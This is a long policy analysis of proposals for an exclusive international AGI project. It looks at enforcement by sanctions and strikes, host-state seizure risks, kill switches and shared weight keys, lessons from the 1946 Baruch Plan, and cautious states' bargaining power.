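The greater danger here is false alarms. The members might be too willing to attack a country that could not hit back, especially since the draft would let them use force against non-members. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and most international lawyers reject preventive force against threats that are not imminent.

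### A nuclear power with its own chip industry

An exclusive project is meant to end a race that is mainly between the United States and China, and almost every penalty is weaker against them than against other states. Both have nuclear weapons and a chip industry, though American companies still rely on TSMC and China is struggling to reproduce the supply chain.

A complete cut-off would therefore hurt either country today. But the United States already restricts China's supply, so China would lose less by breaching the agreement than a country that had been buying chips freely. To restore the threat, the members would first have to let China buy the chips, which would leave it better equipped if it later defected. The threat would weaken again as China's own chip industry improved.

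Wider sanctions would be costly for both sides, and a state that expected superintelligence to make it rich and self-sufficient might be willing to endure them for a few years. Sabotage might delay the defector's project, but the defector could respond in kind, since the punisher's data centres and power grid would also be vulnerable.

Strikes would be the only remaining option. Scher and colleagues' precedents for protective actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. For North Korea after it had tested a bomb, Scher and colleagues cite sanctions.

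Under their draft, the parties promise not to retaliate against a protective action. This may restrain bystanders, but the state under attack would already have broken its main promise or left the agreement, so others could put little trust in its promise not to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A government that had just broken an agreement on AI would find it particularly hard to make that promise credible.

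Supporters of MSADS reply that a conventional strike need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. This shows that a nuclear power may tolerate some attacks on its territory, but Ukraine was responding to an invasion, and its strikes did not threaten to deprive Russia of a technology it considered decisive. A government that valued superintelligence enough to break a treaty for it would have stronger reasons to retaliate.

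A state that feared catastrophe might accept this risk. Suppose that it thinks the defector's project has a chance h of ending in disaster, that a strike would prevent the disaster with probability k, and that a strike carries a probability w of starting a major war. If it considers the war and the AI disaster equally bad, a strike is worthwhile when

w < h × k.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of disaster. At that risk, if a strike has an even chance of working, the state should accept a risk of war of up to 7.5%. The limit falls to 2.5% if the risk of disaster is 5%, and rises to 40% for a government that thinks disaster is 80% likely. The fear of losing to a rival, on which MAIM relies, could raise these limits even for a government that did not expect a catastrophe.

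The threat might deter even if few people believed it. If the defector would lose 20 times as much in a war as it hoped to gain by defecting, d × s would have to exceed only 1/21, or about 5%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the required figure rises to about 10%, which is still low. But a state that kept every promise would then face a 5% chance of attack. The threat would also have to stay low enough for the punisher to accept, because it would lose almost as much in the war as the defector would.

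Scher and colleagues believe leaders will probably be willing to use limited force once they understand the danger from superintelligence. They want the threat of force to deter even governments that wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial. But those governments are the most likely to doubt that anyone would risk a war to stop it. In the shorter published version of their paper, they acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

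A great power that discovered a violation could also join the race instead of striking. MIRI warns that countries with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and race if they are not certain that they can stop a defector. They could usually be fairly confident of stopping a small state, but they would have most reason for doubt if the defector were a nuclear power, and racing would then look safer than starting a war.

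## Rivalry inside the project and outside it

A joint project has to keep its data centres on some country's territory. If that country seized them, the other members would face an opponent that was hard to punish and already had the world's most advanced AI. Premise 5 is that no member could seize the data centres. The larger claim that one project means no race also requires the members to stop competing with one another and strong outsiders to stop competing with the project.

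### What votes can prevent

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", written for Forethought, has unusually detailed safeguards against seizure, mainly by the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power and own 52% of the equity. The other eight founding members would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive the 10% already described, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

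Only countries can vote, and their share of the votes is based on their equity. Most questions need a simple majority, which the United States holds, so it could decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing it and enforcing the treaty.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need the votes of almost all the other founders, or of some later buyers, to reach a two-thirds majority. The plan gives it 52% of the votes but does not explain how this would work while companies held some shares and others were unsold. If those shares did not count, the United States would have a larger percentage of the votes.

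| Shares that carry votes | American share of the vote | Two thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members' only (67% of equity) | 78% | Yes |
| Founding members' and those of countries in good standing (77%) | 67.5% | Yes |
| All shares, if countries hold them all (100%) | 52% | No |

Under a second condition in MacAskill's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries, must also agree to a major decision. This would prevent the United States from acting alone, but his draft treaty leaves it out. The omission would be easy to correct. Without the condition, though, the allies might have no say over the release of a model in the project's early years.

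Neither version lets the other members punish the United States. Enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States holds 52%. The members could penalise Canada for a secret training run if the United States agreed, but the United States could block any penalty against itself for seizing a data centre.

The original Intelsat had similar rules. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

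The United States accepted a cap of 40% in Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973, as its technological lead was shrinking. MacAskill's treaty also provides for a permanent settlement, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the members waited until after AGI to agree on it, the American lead might be much larger. The Intelsat study acknowledges that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to give up control. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

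### Kill switches and divided keys

Because votes cannot restrain the United States, the plan also relies on technical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version that takes several countries to trigger. Each of M countries has a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while at least N messages arrive. With nine countries and N set at four, six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the work.

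A host government could not defeat this switch by cutting the cables, because the machines also stop when they receive no messages. But it would control the building and could try to remove the device that checks the messages. The switch might therefore only delay a seizure, giving the other members time to respond.

The second safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founding members a part, so that unlocking them would take six members. The United States could not unlock a stored model alone, but the other eight could, and they could run it on their half of the computing power.

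A model in use is harder to protect than one in storage, because in practice chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Every data centre running the model would have a working copy, and only the security built into the hardware would keep the host from extracting it. Copying the weights would also be harder to notice than soldiers seizing a data centre, because the original stays in place.

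Neither safeguard protects what people know. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its models, and MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are American or have an American parent, so the US government could pressure them to repeat the work. If a training run had taken six months on all the project's chips, the half in the United States could repeat it in about a year.

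The other founders could threaten to cut off the United States' supply of chips and chip-making equipment. This threat would be strongest early on, while the United States still needed new hardware. As the Intelsat study points out, the United States might depend less on its allies once it had enough chips to develop AGI. That is also when it would have the most reason to take over the project.

A seizure could also start with a faction inside the host government. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a purely American project. She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs, and that a special division prepare for stolen weights and internal power grabs. Other countries could appoint members to such a board, but it would still depend on the host's courts and police to enforce its decisions.

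### Preparing for the project to fail

A member country can prepare to race without seizing anything. Researchers at the project will learn its methods, and some will go home. MacAskill's draft treaty lets members train models using up to 10²⁷ operations without permission, so national laboratories could stay open and use what returning researchers had learned. Larger training runs would need the project's approval and checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

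A government could keep skilled staff, a large stock of chips and a reliable power supply without breaking any rule. These are sensible precautions for a country that doubts the project will last. They also give the other members reason to doubt it, because a well-prepared country would lose less by leaving. In a trust dilemma, each member might respond with its own preparations until a small quarrel was enough to end the project.

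If the project ended, the race that followed could be worse than the one it had replaced. Several governments would know the best training methods, and each would know roughly how far the others had got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors cut their precautions most when they knew one another's capabilities. Barring members from keeping their own AI teams would reduce this danger, but members would then have to trust the project completely.

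### The race with outsiders

If the project excludes China, the main race continues. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western countries' AGI development into one project would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine one another's systems and may publish safety research to appear responsible.

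The effect on China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Pooling Western chips could speed up American development and extend the lead, which would give the project time to slow down later. Suppose the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18. If a merger cut the American time to 9 months and China did not respond, the lead would grow from 6 months to 9. If China also merged its projects and cut its time to 13 months, the lead would shrink to 4.

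A merger could also slow the United States down through bureaucracy or less innovation. China might try to delay it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. Stealing the weights would probably be harder, but China would have more reason to try. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that racing with China would probably intensify and that the merger would probably do more harm than good. It based the second judgement mainly on the danger of concentrating so much power. It also said that it could easily be wrong, for instance if China lacked the chips to keep up. MacAskill later proposed sharing control among allies to reduce the concentration of power, but this would do nothing to reassure a country outside the alliance.

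A project that included both powers would address their rivalry directly. Each would have people inside who could see what the project was building, and any large training run elsewhere would break an agreement both had signed. But each would worry that the other might seize the project's data centres. If either hosted most of them, the other would have to rely on safeguards that might only delay a takeover. If they divided the data centres equally, each would have enough hardware to start a national programme immediately.

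Security would be harder too. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep its code and models from spies. In a project with both powers, the spies might work for a member state that is entitled to take part. The Intelsat study suggests that founders could keep full technical access and give later members less. That would protect the technology, but China would have to trust a project it could not fully inspect.

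MacAskill proposes inviting China to join as a non-founding member. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the votes, so China couldn't do it even if it bought all of the 23% on sale. The United States could block any major decision and make most other decisions alone. China would have to give up independent frontier development for a minority share in a project that its main rival controlled. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected an offer with a similar imbalance.

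### The plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The State Department asked five consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to bring atomic energy under international control. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous part of the industry. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose committee appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, their chairman.

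The consultants first considered inspection and unanimously rejected relying on it alone. Many of the steps in producing material for power stations and for bombs are the same, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended. By one estimate, a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and an agency that did no research would fail to recognise new ways of making a bomb. Above all, countries would still be rivals in a dangerous industry, and their suspicion of one another would give them a reason to work in secret.

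*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. The report argued that if anyone other than the authority opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a danger signal, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. An exclusive AI project applies the same logic when it treats any large training run outside the project as a violation.

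According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would probably be unable to defend its plants, because its guards would be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. The report proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if a government seized those on its own territory, its rivals would still have similar ones. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The report estimated that a country that seized a plant would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

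Spreading AI data centres among countries would give less protection. If the kill switch failed, a country that seized a data centre with a working model could use the model almost immediately. MacAskill's division of computing power would also leave the United States far ahead of any other member, because eight countries would share the half outside its borders. They could match the United States only by acting together.

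### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch kept its idea of international ownership but added penalties. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, records that he wanted these to be "immediate and certain", with no Security Council member able to veto them.

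Baruch opposed a veto because it would have let the Soviet Union or the United States block its own punishment. But the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations and the Soviet Union could not, so without a veto Moscow could expect to lose important votes. MacAskill's voting rules create a similar imbalance by giving the United States an effective veto and denying one to China.

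Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons. Countries would destroy all existing weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), a Russian account sympathetic to the Soviet side. Compliance checks would come only after the ban was in force. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto, and later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

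The two governments also disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the American plan, the Authority would first take control of raw materials, which meant surveying Soviet territory for uranium. Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the outset. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that if the arrangement broke down during the transition, the atomic plants in the United States would leave the country "in a favorable position". Moscow had good reason to worry about that advantage, though it may have reassured Americans.

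Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have borne the risk instead, because it would have destroyed its bombs before inspectors could tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) reports that the Soviet Union was willing to join an international authority after a ban, provided that the authority answered to the Security Council. This would have given Moscow a veto over the authority.

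The UN commission endorsed the American approach at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not carry out the plan without Soviet agreement. A year after Baruch's speech, Gromyko presented another control plan, which Time dismissed as "cut from old cloth". The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The commission closed in 1952. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the American plan had proposed.

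Different terms, such as another voting rule, would not have saved the Baruch Plan if either the American or the Soviet government was negotiating mainly to look cooperative. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that such radical schemes can attract broad support, but that it may be "tenuous and cynical".

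Sequencing concessions would be less difficult for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to give up, so any sequence of steps was bound to demand unequal concessions. The United States and China both have advanced models and large numbers of chips. They could admit inspectors and stop their largest training runs on the same day, though the leading country would still have better models and more experience if the agreement collapsed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests a different lesson for AI, that a single monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

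### Joint development or inspection alone

The consultants' best argument for joint development was that inspectors must understand the technology at least as well as the people they inspect. The argument applies to AI because a limit on computation has to fall as training methods improve. A project at the frontier would discover many of these improvements itself and could see when the limit had become too high. Inspectors who did no research might not learn of a new method until a laboratory had used it.

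Members of a joint project would also share knowledge of its progress. Under an inspection-only agreement, a government may know how many chips its rival has but not what the rival's models can do. A government with staff inside the project could see the results for itself. It could also use the AI and share in the benefits, which can make racing less attractive.

But the same access spreads know-how. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first negotiations might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. It also seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb that quickly. The Soviet Union built one in about four years, with help from spies in the American project. Staff in a joint AI project would learn far more than negotiators, including which expensive experiments had failed.

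The project would also build an advanced system worth seizing. Under an inspection-only agreement that stopped frontier training, a government that broke the rules could seize chips or existing models, but nobody would have built the more advanced system. If the agreement let national programmes continue, each government would already control its own models and would gain less by taking over a shared site. Inspection alone would still leave the danger of a takeover within a country, but it would not gather the best hardware, researchers and models from many countries in one place.

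States also have to agree on less to start inspections than to start a joint project. The founders of a joint project must decide where to build, whom to employ, how to vote and who owns the results. The original Intelsat took two years to set up after Congress passed the necessary law, although it began as a small group of American allies and its technology was much less dangerous than AI. States would also argue over access and secrecy in an inspection agreement, but two rivals could begin with inspectors at their largest data centres.

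Some AI safety advocates consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction for this reason. They point out that people use the name for very different things, including a safety institute, a European competitor to American companies and a single project for the whole world. Governments are most likely to fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading ones, which would do little for safety. Merging all the leading laboratories and pausing work elsewhere could do much more, but the advocates see little chance of it. They want governments to agree on forbidden kinds of AI development first and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA.

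Their case depends on the view that safety needs enforcement and political will more than it needs research. If nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI, inspectors could stop dangerous work but could not make it safe, while a joint laboratory might help make it safe. Their own proposal also needs political will, since a government that refuses to merge its laboratories may also refuse to let foreign inspectors close them. Still, a ban with inspectors requires less of governments than an exclusive project, which needs the same ban and a shared laboratory.

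Bostrom also doubts that any joint project feasible now would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. The original Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from launching a rival satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. He thinks the United States and China are very unlikely to close their own AI programmes for a joint one.

He proposes opening ownership of AGI companies to investors around the world. In one version, a single American company develops AGI, and foreign governments, including rivals, may buy shares up to a limit for each country, such as 20%. The company would put some of its data centres abroad, and the American government would promise not to nationalise it. Existing property law would protect the owners. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

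This could be quicker than negotiating a new international organisation, and governments could add inspections later. But a share of the profits may bring little control. In Bostrom's illustration, the founders' shares have 1,000 votes each and everyone else's have one. If the founders held 1% of all shares, they would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but a company's existing owners may not agree.

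The American government could also still regulate the company, stop its work or restrict its exports. Bostrom acknowledges that a country worried about this might build its own AGI even if it owned many shares and trusted the promise not to nationalise. He expects shareholding to reduce the urgency or size of rival programmes at the margin, and thinks it might persuade a rival to step back if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

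## Whether the project gives cautious states bargaining power

A joint project that failed to end the race might still be worth joining if it let cautious states slow the others down. Supporters of this argument think a government that joins can trade its cooperation for a slower pace, rather than only objecting from outside. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill expects that American allies would have more bargaining power, and could act as a stronger check on the United States, if they formed a coalition before negotiating to set up the project.

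A state's bargaining power depends on what the other side would lose by refusing its terms. A cautious state might offer knowledge, withhold equipment, block a decision, or threaten to leave and race. A state that can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the leader in AI shares discoveries and the laggard agrees not to race. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will lead to "transformative AI". The first state to reach it benefits in every later period, and the other state loses. Until then, both states benefit from ordinary discoveries, and each benefits more from a discovery its rival lacks.

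Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

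Whether the leader and the laggard keep the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one example, both keep it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes, since when they cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share at any gap.

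Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing when payments can't. If the leader paid the laggard to stop research, the gap would widen with every discovery until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would race while it still could. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. In some of the model's cases only payments work, but MacAskill's plan has the same problem as payments, because countries in good standing would share in the project's benefits without learning how to build its AI. As they fell further behind, the project would have less reason to keep its promises to them.

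Some of these bargains hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard would have to pay for that research and could not openly use the results, and an accident would expose it and end its supply of technology from the leader. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are common or damaging, the laggard does better by complying. In other cases the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader expects it to cheat and never offers the bargain.

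If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead hand over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule, and the laggard only has to check that each one arrives. This bargain can collapse through bad luck if the leader runs out of discoveries to share. Stafford and Trager do not show that a bargain would survive if neither side could monitor the other.

The bargain halves the risk of accidents in each period compared with a two-state race, but its main limitation for a cautious state is that the leader keeps working at full speed. With the numbers in the example, the leader would reach transformative AI after 25 periods on average.

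Only a state with advanced knowledge can make this offer, and in 2026 neither of the two leading governments wanted to go slowly. A cautious state that is behind could use its ability to race as leverage, but it might get only technology in return. Stafford and Trager give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical example. Several countries that might have built bombs within a decade objected to the American and Soviet draft, and won promises of help with civilian nuclear energy. In the model's terms, they were close enough to building a bomb that a deal with them was worthwhile, and far enough from it to accept one. They mostly gained access to technology, and the superpowers kept adding warheads for years.

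### Control over supplies

A country that makes essential equipment can make a slower project a condition of supplying it. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-speed memory. MacAskill suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold their products from the United States or to supply China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI or build a rival system, an "Airbus for AGI".

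He admits that these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to take greater risks if they believe that AGI is near and that another country's success could leave them powerless. He also thinks that the threats "might not need to be particularly credible", because his plan requires only a small concession from the United States, which would still control most decisions. Slowing down would be a much larger concession, so threats meant to secure it would need to be more credible.

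Withholding equipment suits a cautious state because it slows AI development, which the state wants anyway. The state would lose sales and American goodwill, but it would not make a disaster more likely. Supplying China instead would probably intensify the race.

The supply chain also limits what one country can do alone. To deprive American companies of chips, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from selling to TSMC in Taiwan, which would hurt Taiwan as well. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. A cut-off would also take time to hurt American companies, because existing data centres would keep running.

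Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it benefits from the controls it recommends. But if Chhabra is right, the supplier countries control something that both great powers badly need.

MIRI would encourage more countries to join a ban on superintelligence by letting those that joined use the members' computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial work. This access and the chip embargo on countries that refused would together give the founding members bargaining power over reluctant smaller states. The arrangement would help a small cautious state slow the United States or China only if both had already agreed to the ban.

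### Votes and vetoes

A veto is most useful to a cautious state in an exclusive project, because nobody else may lawfully build what the project has rejected. Under MacAskill's proposed rule, major decisions would need the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four could block one. His examples of major decisions include choosing a model's aims but do not include starting a larger training run. If starting such a run counted as an ordinary decision, the allies could keep a dangerous model from its users but could not stop the United States from having it built.

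A veto is also weak if the blocked member would do well outside the project. Suppose that the United States values a fast project at 10, a slow one at 7 and racing alone at 6. If its allies veto the fast project, it will accept the slow one. But if racing alone is worth 8, it will leave, and the allies will lose their influence over it. With half of the project's data centres and many of the leading AI companies on its territory, the United States might find leaving attractive. The allies' veto therefore depends on something else making it less attractive to leave, such as a threat to the country's chip supply.

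### The threat to leave and race

A cautious state might threaten to leave and build its own system unless the project slowed down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat is persuasive only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out, and that doing so would often hurt both sides. The more a state fears a race, the more it would hurt itself by starting one.

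In RAND's model, two racing states create no more danger than one. The table uses the same values as before (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3), except that the catastrophe cost is higher when both states race. The numbers are illustrative.

| State | Cost if one races | Cost if both race | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1 |
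| Less fearful | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Either state in a game of chicken | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3 |

The cautious state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so the less fearful state can ignore its threat to race. The less fearful state does better by racing, and its payoff is 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the cautious state. Stafford and Trager mention this difficulty as a subject for future research, noting that an organisation or government devoted to safety may be unable to threaten credibly to act unsafely.

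The result changes if a second racer adds no danger. The cautious state would then get 4 by joining a race and 2.4 by staying out, so it could credibly threaten to race if another state did. It still could not credibly threaten to start a race while everyone else held back, because it would get 5.6 instead of 6. No one knows how much danger a second racer would add. A state without many chips or researchers could not make either threat.

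Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to bind itself in advance. A treaty could automatically lift the ban on outside work if the project exceeded an agreed speed. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A cautious government could warn that a quarrel over speed might bring to power a successor willing to race. But both methods work by creating a real risk of the race the cautious state wants to avoid.

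A state could more safely threaten to leave the project without racing, and to withdraw its money, staff and equipment. Stafford and Trager suggest that a safety-minded government or organisation could also promise to help the most careful of several competitors if any of the others cut corners. Similarly, a lobby can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent, and it never has to pay if the threat works. Stafford and Trager have not modelled this idea, and the help could still speed up AI development if the threat failed.

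### When the less fearful state holds out

In a game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does, as in the last row of the table. A state in this position should race if it sees more than a 40% chance that its rival will hold back. If it put the harm from mutual racing at 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be 70%. The less a state fears disaster, the longer it can refuse to give way, and a rival that knows this has more reason to hold back.

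Negotiations over the speed of a joint project could go the same way. The cautious members would expect to suffer most if talks failed and a race followed, so they would be under more pressure to accept a fast project. Governments would also have a reason to hide their fears. A leader who publicly warns of catastrophe may persuade others that the danger is real, but also reveals how much he would concede to avoid it.

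A laggard can also benefit from recklessness. In the "Subversion" world described by Roussel and colleagues, it races while the leader pauses. MIRI expects similar trouble if only some countries adopt a ban. If the leading country stopped alone, the second would catch up and continue development. Companies outside the ban could undercut regulated competitors, which would then lobby their own governments against joining. Researchers might also move to countries without restrictions.

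The laggard could demand technology or money in return for stopping. The leader might gain by agreeing, but other countries would then have a reason to start AI programmes in the hope of a similar deal. A laggard that imports its chips could not demand as much as China could, because the leader and its allies could cut off its supply instead of making a deal.

### Before signing, as a member and outside

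A state can lose leverage by joining a project. Before signing, the Netherlands could refuse to supply lithography machines unless the treaty limited the project's speed. MacAskill's case for American membership shows how valuable those supplies might be. He suggests that the treaty could give the United States priority access to advanced chips, guarantee it a certain number and perhaps reserve the best ones for the project.

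Once the Netherlands had agreed to such terms, withholding machines would breach the treaty. It would have gained a vote and, if its staff worked at the project, earlier warning of danger. But it could be outvoted on how fast the project should move, and it would have little left to bargain with. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make leaving harder still, because a state that withdrew would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This rule is meant to stop a reckless member from leaving to race, but it would also take bargaining power from a cautious one.

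The Netherlands would therefore need to get its speed limit into the treaty before it gave up control of its supplies. It could also promise machines one year at a time and renew only if the project had kept to the limit.

A supplier that stayed out could still withhold its products, but it would have no vote and might learn little about the project's work. MacAskill warns that countries outside an American AGI programme would have little control over the technology and, at worst, could lose all power. Fear of this could push a supplier into signing on poor terms. Forming a coalition would help suppliers resist, because the United States could not then offer one of them a better deal to abandon the rest.

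Most countries have neither essential supplies nor a frontier AI programme, so they have little leverage to lose. Even a small vote in the project could improve their position.

### The pledges of 2026

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose a halt to training.

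Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

The two governments were less receptive. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer think the Chinese government may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

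OpenAI's response shows that a leading company can persuade a rival to copy a safety measure, but the measure was a small sacrifice compared with slowing down. Evaluators can report whether a company keeps its promises, but OpenAI had not promised Anthropic any particular speed. Anthropic also hadn't threatened to race if OpenAI refused, so the episode is no evidence of whether such a threat would work.

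Companies also influence one another in ways that states do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practices. Governments do not recruit from the same pool of people, and the United States would not give up a military advantage to attract staff. The American government could also enforce an agreement between American companies, but no authority can enforce one between the United States and China.

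Competition can defeat self-regulation even between companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It points out that the stakes are higher between states. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major AI developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain. The American government could also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

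Amodei's proposal offered China little in return for restraint. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and insisted that a slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies. China could therefore have refused his terms even if it shared his fears. Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. In Stafford and Trager's model, unlike in Amodei's proposal, the leader gives technology to the laggard.

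In his November essay, Amodei conceded that a company has more influence when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators and that a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. He proposed laws that would include speed limits, but still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race. A cautious state that built up its AI programme to gain influence over a joint project would also risk encouraging others to race.

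### What the middle powers have tried

Several smaller governments want international control of AI. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed creating an international agency to oversee frontier AI and requiring risk assessments before a model is released, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney has called for a global institution to supervise the AI industry independently of the companies. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he called the absence of global governance "an enormous risk" (NDTV, *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*). He wanted countries to at least develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. He had raised the matter with Xi Jinping, but Canada's account of their meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls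 for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

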